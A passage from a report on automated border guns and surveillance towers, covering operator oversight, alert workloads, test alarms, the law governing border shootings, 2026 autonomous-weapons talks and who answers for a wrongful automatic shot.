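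These are simulated results, and different assumptions would change them. Averaged over a long run, the organisation with the stronger checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the one with the weaker checker. But these averages hold only if errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. On an armed border, an enemy can disable the sensors and then attack, as Hamas did in 2023, and in that case performance during the failure matters more than the average.

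Some evidence from medicine suggests that people lose skills in this way. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before AI assistance was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or working conditions may explain part of the fall.

Training people after the software fails may be too late. If operators lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to have any effect, they need to start with 37% more skill than the minimum to stay above it until then. An agency could also lower the threshold for raising an alarm during the failure. In the model, allowing false alarms on 20% of normal cases instead of 5% raises initial detection in the stronger checker's organisation from 21.5% to 50.6%, but it would also give more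 alerts to operators who already have too many.

### When the supervisor loses the link

Weak communications can cut off the supervisor, but a poor connection can be more misleading than none. In *A Study on Establishing Scientific Guard Systems based on TVWS*, Shin, Kim and Baik (2023) write that the South Korean army's tactical network has gaps in reception and too little bandwidth to carry video smoothly, and they propose a wireless network that uses vacant television frequencies. On the US northern border, poor mobile coverage also delays pictures from remote sensors. If a picture arrives a minute late, someone walking at 5 km/h has moved about 83 metres. The operator can still approve a shot, so a human is formally in the loop, but the decision is based on where the person was a minute earlier.

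One safeguard is to lock the gun unless it is receiving a continuous signal from the operator's station and the operator has a current picture. An enemy with a jammer could then disarm it, so the state would need a second link or soldiers nearby. Letting the gun fire on its own when it loses contact would prevent jamming from disarming it, but a jammer or a storm could then remove human control.

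### Fewer alerts, regular tests and second opinions

Reducing false alarms helps the operator more than asking them to be more attentive. If an independent sensor provided the second check from the earlier example, the operator of 40 towers would get about 49 alerts per shift instead of 290, and would have almost ten minutes for each. However, the system would miss two or three more intruders per shift.

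Without better sensors, an agency can give each operator fewer towers. With 16 towers, an alert arrives about every four minutes, so an operator who spends two minutes on each alert is busy half the time. If all 2,300 planned American towers behaved like the invented one, covering them day and night would take about 600 full-time operators at 16 towers each, compared with about 240 at 40 each. Limiting each operator's alerts per hour would be better than fixing the number of towers, because the agency would then add operators on windy nights, when alerts increase.

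Test alarms can show whether operators are paying attention. The agency would mix recorded images of people into the normal alerts and count how many the operator recognises. Fifteen tests per shift would add about 5% to the workload. Twenty shifts would produce 300 results, enough to estimate a recognition rate of 90% to within three or four percentage points. Regular tests would also give operators less reason to expect an alert to be false. But operators might start to assume that a real person is a test, so the system should reveal each test as soon as the operator answers. If the system controls a gun, tests should run only while the gun is locked, because an operator who thinks an image is a test may approve a real shot.

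Gan and Gan recommend testing people with and without the automated checker, on cases they have not seen before. For border operators, this means some sessions with the detection software switched off. They also point to nuclear power, where US reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their active status. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. A border agency could set similar minimums for unaided watching, although hours alone would not show that operators could still find people.

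Requiring two people to approve a shot can catch mistakes by one of them. Suppose each wrongly approves firing at 10% of harmless people. If their errors are independent, both approve firing at only 1%. If half of each person's errors come from pictures that would mislead anyone, that figure rises to just over 5%. They should therefore decide before hearing each other's answer, and preferably with different information. Requiring two approvals also blocks some justified shots. If each person independently approves 90% of them, both approve only 81%.

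A second person with the same information may add very little. Four Marines followed Esequiel Hernández through Redford, and none of them had been told that he regularly took his goats there.

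## Which law applies and who answers for a mistake

The rules for a border guard, or for an automated gun that replaces one, depend on whether there is an armed conflict, not on whether the guard is a soldier. The Marines who followed Esequiel Hernández in Texas had trained for combat, but there was no armed conflict there, so they had no more right to kill him than police officers would have had.

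### Is there an armed conflict?

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 apply whenever two states use armed force against each other. Fighting between a state and a non-state group also counts as armed conflict if the group is organised and the violence is prolonged, a test that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out in the *Tadić* case in 1995. Smuggling and illegal crossings do not meet this test, however many people take part.

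Governments sometimes claim that the law of armed conflict applies. In October 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, a claim that many international lawyers disputed. Even if the claim were correct, it would not make a migrant, or a villager with a rifle, a lawful target.

Korea is a harder case because the 1953 armistice stopped the fighting but no peace treaty followed, and lawyers disagree about whether an armed conflict continues while nobody is shooting. In practice, South Korean soldiers warn North Korean troops and then fire warning shots, which is closer to policing than to war. Even during a war, most lawyers would apply the policing rules to soldiers who stop a farmer for entering a closed zone, because that is police work.

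### When border police may shoot

The most widely used statement of those rules is the UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990). Courts rely on it when they interpret the right to life, although it is not a treaty. Officers may fire at a person only to counter an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or for a few similarly grave reasons, and only if milder means would not work. They must normally give a warning before firing, and they may kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

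Crossing a border without permission, running away and ignoring a loudspeaker don't threaten anyone's life. A shot is even less likely to be lawful at a remote site, because if the gun stands alone 2 km from the intruder and its operator is in a bunker, there is usually nobody for the shot to protect.

The European Court of Human Rights has considered an automatic border weapon. In the early 1970s East Germany began fitting its border fence with SM-70 devices, which sprayed steel fragments when someone disturbed a wire. After reunification, German courts convicted several East German leaders over the deaths of people who had tried to flee. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the European court found that the convictions of three of them did not violate their rights, and it criticised the mines and automatic devices as indiscriminate. The comparison with a modern gun is not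 exact, because a modern gun can warn people and distinguish them from deer. But the victims had only tried to cross a border without permission, and the court did not accept that as a reason to kill them.

Human Rights Watch is also concerned about discrimination because developers' biases can enter a system through its programming or training data. An operator who does not understand how the system reached its result may be unable to correct it before the weapon fires.

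### What soldiers must check before an attack

In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, even if they are asleep. This is the main legal difference from policing, and it makes misidentifying someone much more dangerous. Three duties limit the risk to civilians. Distinction means attacking only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to check the target and spare civilians.

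Proportionality allows some incidental harm to people near a lawful target, but it does not allow a commander to accept a certain number of mistaken shootings in return for stopping infiltrators. The earlier formula that weighed a wrongful shot against a missed intruder can help someone choose a threshold, but it is not a legal test.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether that person is one. Both Koreas, Britain and every EU member have joined the Protocol, while the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not. The Pentagon long denied that this rule bound the United States, but since 2023 it has instructed commanders in its law-of-war manual to presume that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise. States also differ over how much doubt triggers the presumption.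 Britain declared when it ratified the Protocol that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information.

A guard who knows only that somebody is in a closed strip must presume that the person is a civilian. The guard needs further evidence before attacking, because the fact that the strip is supposed to be empty does not overcome that presumption.

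Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides this duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, applying the law to it and singling out the actual person or object. He points out that knowing mobile rocket launchers are military does not show whether the object in front of a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The duty concerns the particular target, so nobody can complete it when switching on a weapon that will find its own targets later.

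Sari contrasts this with the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which suggests that the operator must complete the check before launching the weapon. Under that rule, an automatic gun probably could not lawfully fire at people on foot, because a commander who activates it at dusk cannot have verified somebody who arrives at 3 a.m. Sari's view allows part of the check to take place after activation. But a gun that treats any human as an enemy, like the SGR-A1, checks only that the target is human, so the legal judgement depends entirely on what the commander has assumed about the area.

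### One walker under both sets of rules

Suppose a thermal camera shows one person 2 km away, walking towards a border fence at night. The table shows the case at each stage as the guards learn more.

| What the guards know | Policed frontier | Armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is walking towards the fence | Send a patrol | Presume a civilian and keep checking |
| The walker ignores a warning | Still no reason to shoot | Doubt remains, because the walker may be deaf, lost or defecting |
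| The walker carries a rifle | Approach with care; shoot only if the walker imminently threatens a life | Doubt remains where farmers or hunters carry rifles |
| The walker is an enemy soldier on a raid | Not applicable in peacetime | They may attack, if the expected harm to civilians nearby is not excessive |
| The walker surrenders or lies wounded | Arrest or give medical help | They must not attack, and must care for the wounded |

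Both sets of rules forbid guards from shooting someone if all they know is that he is walking. The rules differ once the guards have good evidence that he is an enemy soldier, and no public documentation shows that any gun now on a border can obtain that evidence by itself.

### Why there is no permitted error rate

Under both bodies of law, a mistaken attack is judged by whether the person who decided on it had good reason to think the target was lawful. Neither sets a permitted error rate for weapons, whether 1% or any other figure. In *Galić* (2003), a case about the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether it was reasonable, given the information available at the time, to believe that the person attacked was a combatant.

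Error rates and records of who enters the area are still evidence. In the closed strip described earlier, most people who appeared armed were harmless, so a commander with those records could not reasonably assume that an armed figure was hostile, even if the software recognised rifles perfectly. During a mass assault, the same assumption would be reasonable. A single permitted error rate for the software would not reflect this difference, because the detector works equally well in both cases.

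After a mistaken shot, a commander would need to show what was known about the people who enter the area, how the weapon had performed at similar range and in similar weather, and which further checks were possible. If a patrol or a phone call could safely have settled the matter, the commander would have to explain why nobody tried either.

Because there is no number, a ministry can call its weapon reliable without publishing its error rate, which leaves outsiders with nothing to compare with a standard.

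### The American directive and people on foot

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It does not cover the surveillance towers because it binds the Pentagon, not CBP, and because it does not apply to unarmed platforms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

For armed systems, the directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require someone to approve each shot. Testers have to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask the operator for more input. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the weapon has to go through testing again.

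Weapons covered by the directive's senior review need approval from three officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The 2023 version exempts some operator-supervised defensive weapons, including those that protect occupied installations from very fast or massed attacks. But this exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning objects such as missiles and drones. The exemption in the 2012 version also excluded weapons that select humans as targets.

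A gun that automatically picks out people on foot therefore does not qualify, whether it guards an occupied post or an empty stretch of fence. The directive does not ban such a gun, but senior officials could approve it, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive their review for urgent military need. The Congressional Research Service says a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

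These rules may not last. A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Bloomberg story reposted by Formosa Deportiva. NDTV's version of the story, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reports that targeting doctrine revised in April describes a future in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two accounts are compatible because the official was describing current practice, while the doctrine concerns the future.

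### British policy and the EU's AI Act

British defence officials are considering dropping a requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Even if that is true, a new policy would not release British commanders from their duty to verify targets under Additional Protocol I, though it could change who or what carries out part of the check.

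The EU's AI Act (2024) does not apply to AI that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover an army's sentry gun. But it classes AI as high-risk if authorities use it in border control to detect, recognise or identify people, except when they are only verifying travel documents. A border surveillance tower that reports people without trying to identify them can therefore be high-risk.

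The maker of such a tower will have to state its accuracy and the measures used to calculate it in the instructions for use. The design will have to let a human supervisor understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override the output and stop the system. These duties do not apply yet. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum detection rate. Border systems go into a part of the EU's register that the public cannot see.

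The word "exclusively" will matter on Europe's eastern border, where border guards and soldiers may share equipment. If police use a tower for ordinary border control, the Act covers it even if an army uses it too. A government could still argue that the whole system serves national security, and a court might have to decide.

### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts adopted a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument. At a later preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the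 text "a monumental result". Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute.

The elements describe an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained shortly before the adoption that what matters is the weapon's capability, not what its designers intended. On that reading, a Super aEgis II that its owner has had set up to fire without an operator would count as autonomous even when an operator approves each shot. He also distinguished a specific group chosen by military personnel, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the weapon selects the targets. "Any person in the strip" is a category, so a gun given that instruction would also count.

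The group's earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called on states to limit a weapon's types of target, its duration and area of operation, and the number of engagements it could carry out alone, to keep it within a defined perimeter, and to use it only against military objects. A fixed gun meets a limit on area almost automatically because it cannot move. A limit on duration would be much harder to meet for a gun that is ready to fire all year, and restricting targets to military objects would rule out firing at people.

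At least some of these limits probably survived. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that he had split one control measure in two and kept both parts because many states considered the second essential. His description fits the measure on target types, duration and area. Türkiye's statement the next day still refers to the next measure by its original letter, which suggests nobody had deleted either part. The limit to military objects is less likely to have survived, since the ICRC was still asking states in August to add a similar one.

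According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text dropped references to design, development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after objections from Russia, the United States and others. Its scope also narrowed from all international law to the law of armed conflict. This last change is especially important for border guns because the text offers no guidance on policing a border.

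A paragraph in the December draft would have required states not to make, buy or transfer autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law of armed conflict. In den Bosch had already removed this paragraph, which Austria said dealt with manufacturing and other issues. He explained that some delegations objected to "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Without the paragraph, the elements cover exports less fully, although foreign buyers have already acquired sentry guns.

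South Korea, which has more of these guns on its border than any other state with public records, was ready to accept the 3 September draft without changes. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new obligations and that human judgement did not mean constant direct control.

### Two more years of talks

Support for negotiating binding rules was growing before the review conference in November. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 of the convention's member states in favour in August, and the number reached 70 in September, according to Human Rights Watch. Those 70 states are about 55% of the members, but decisions require consensus, so one objection can block them. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed negotiating a binding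 instrument, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one, and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

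In its working paper for the September talks, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target humans directly. Other autonomous weapons could target only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, and not civilian objects that have become targets through their use. These rules would prevent a border gun from firing automatically at people. They might also prevent it from firing automatically at many cheap drones, because a shop-bought drone is not military by nature even if a soldier is flying it.

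Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and any that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A gun that waits for an operator's approval could remain legal under these proposals. Sari writes that states that wanted a broad definition worried that a weapon could fall outside the rules if someone rubber-stamped the machine's choices.

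The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough (bdnews24, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, both prefer national guidelines, and the United States wanted flexibility on human judgement in the September text. Russia told the preparatory meeting that humans must control these weapons but that each state should decide how. The American case is stronger for a gun that shoots down missiles than for one that shoots people, because people are much harder to recognise as lawful targets.

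### Who answers for one wrongful shot

Suppose an automatic gun in a closed border strip kills an unarmed defector at 3 a.m. The software correctly labelled him a person. An officer had switched the gun on after a report of infiltrators, and an operator was watching the screen. Before delivery, the ministry had asked the maker to change the safeguards so that the gun could fire without approval.

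The operator is the easiest person to blame and may have had the least control. If the first burst began before anyone could react, a court would have little reason to convict the operator. It would have more reason if the man had raised his hands during a 30-second countdown and the operator had seen him and done nothing.

The officer who activated the gun is a stronger candidate for criminal responsibility. If records showed that most people who entered the strip were harmless, switching the gun on might be reckless. Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime depends on the court. In *Galić*, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it for the crime of attacking civilians, while the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. In peacetime, national laws on murder and manslaughter would apply.

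Under the doctrine of command responsibility, more senior commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to the gun itself because a machine cannot commit a crime, but it would cover a general who ignored reports that an officer was using the gun unlawfully. A general who ordered the unlawful use could be guilty for giving the order.

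The state is responsible for what its soldiers do on duty, and in an armed conflict it can owe compensation for violations even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Compensation requires a violation, however, so if the officer took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, the state may owe the dead man's family nothing under the law of armed conflict.

Policing law can go further and cover how a state planned an operation. In *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the killing of three IRA members by British soldiers in Gibraltar. The soldiers believed the three were about to detonate a bomb, but the suspects were unarmed and had no detonator. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot, but found by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated the right to life through its planning and control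 of the operation. With an automatic gun, people make almost all their decisions during planning, so a court could examine the purchase, the tests and the order to activate it.

The maker's liability depends on national law and on what it told the buyer. In the United States, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects military contractors from many claims over defective designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A maker that changed the safeguards at the ministry's written request might have a good defence under that rule, unless it hid poor test results.

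### Is there an accountability gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when a sufficiently autonomous weapon makes a choice its designers and commanders could not predict or control, it is unfair to blame any of them and pointless to blame the machine. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej applies a similar argument to weapons that keep learning after deployment. If such a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, it could be hard to decide who is responsible among the commander, operator, developer, engineers and the authority that certified it. The certification also becomes less meaningful as the software changes.

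States that consider existing law sufficient can reply that people always decide to build, buy and activate a weapon. The December draft likewise says that states and individuals cannot transfer responsibility to machines, and Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed that wording. Areej's own example from Ukraine partly supports the reply. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, and investigators found no antenna through which an operator could have controlled it. Ukrainian commanders concluded that it had been fully autonomous, but somebody had still decided to launch it at a place where civilians live.

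The reply works best for a stationary gun whose software doesn't change. Its owner chose the site, knows or can find out who goes there, and can test the gun before loading it. Sparrow's problem remains if an unforeseeable fault makes the software mistake a person for a deer. But if the owner set the gun to shoot everyone and it shoots a defector, it has worked as the owner planned. Weapons that keep learning pose an additional problem, which can be remedied by locking the software after testing and testing it again after every update.

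Honest mistakes can still go unpunished and uncompensated, as they can with human guards. Nobody stood trial for killing Hernández, although the government paid his family. An automatic gun can make this more likely by dividing the decision among many people, each of whom can blame somebody else. A long chain of command does not have to protect everyone in it. German courts convicted both the leaders who ran East Germany's border system and individual guards who had shot people, but only after reunification, when the state that gave the orders no longer existed.

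In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed closing part of the gap by making states pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons, without anyone having to prove a crime. This would help victims' families more than a search for one guilty person, but they would need a court or claims body they could use. A state could also make blame easier to trace by requiring a named officer to sign each activation with its reasons and end time, and by storing the gun's images and commands where that officer cannot delete them.
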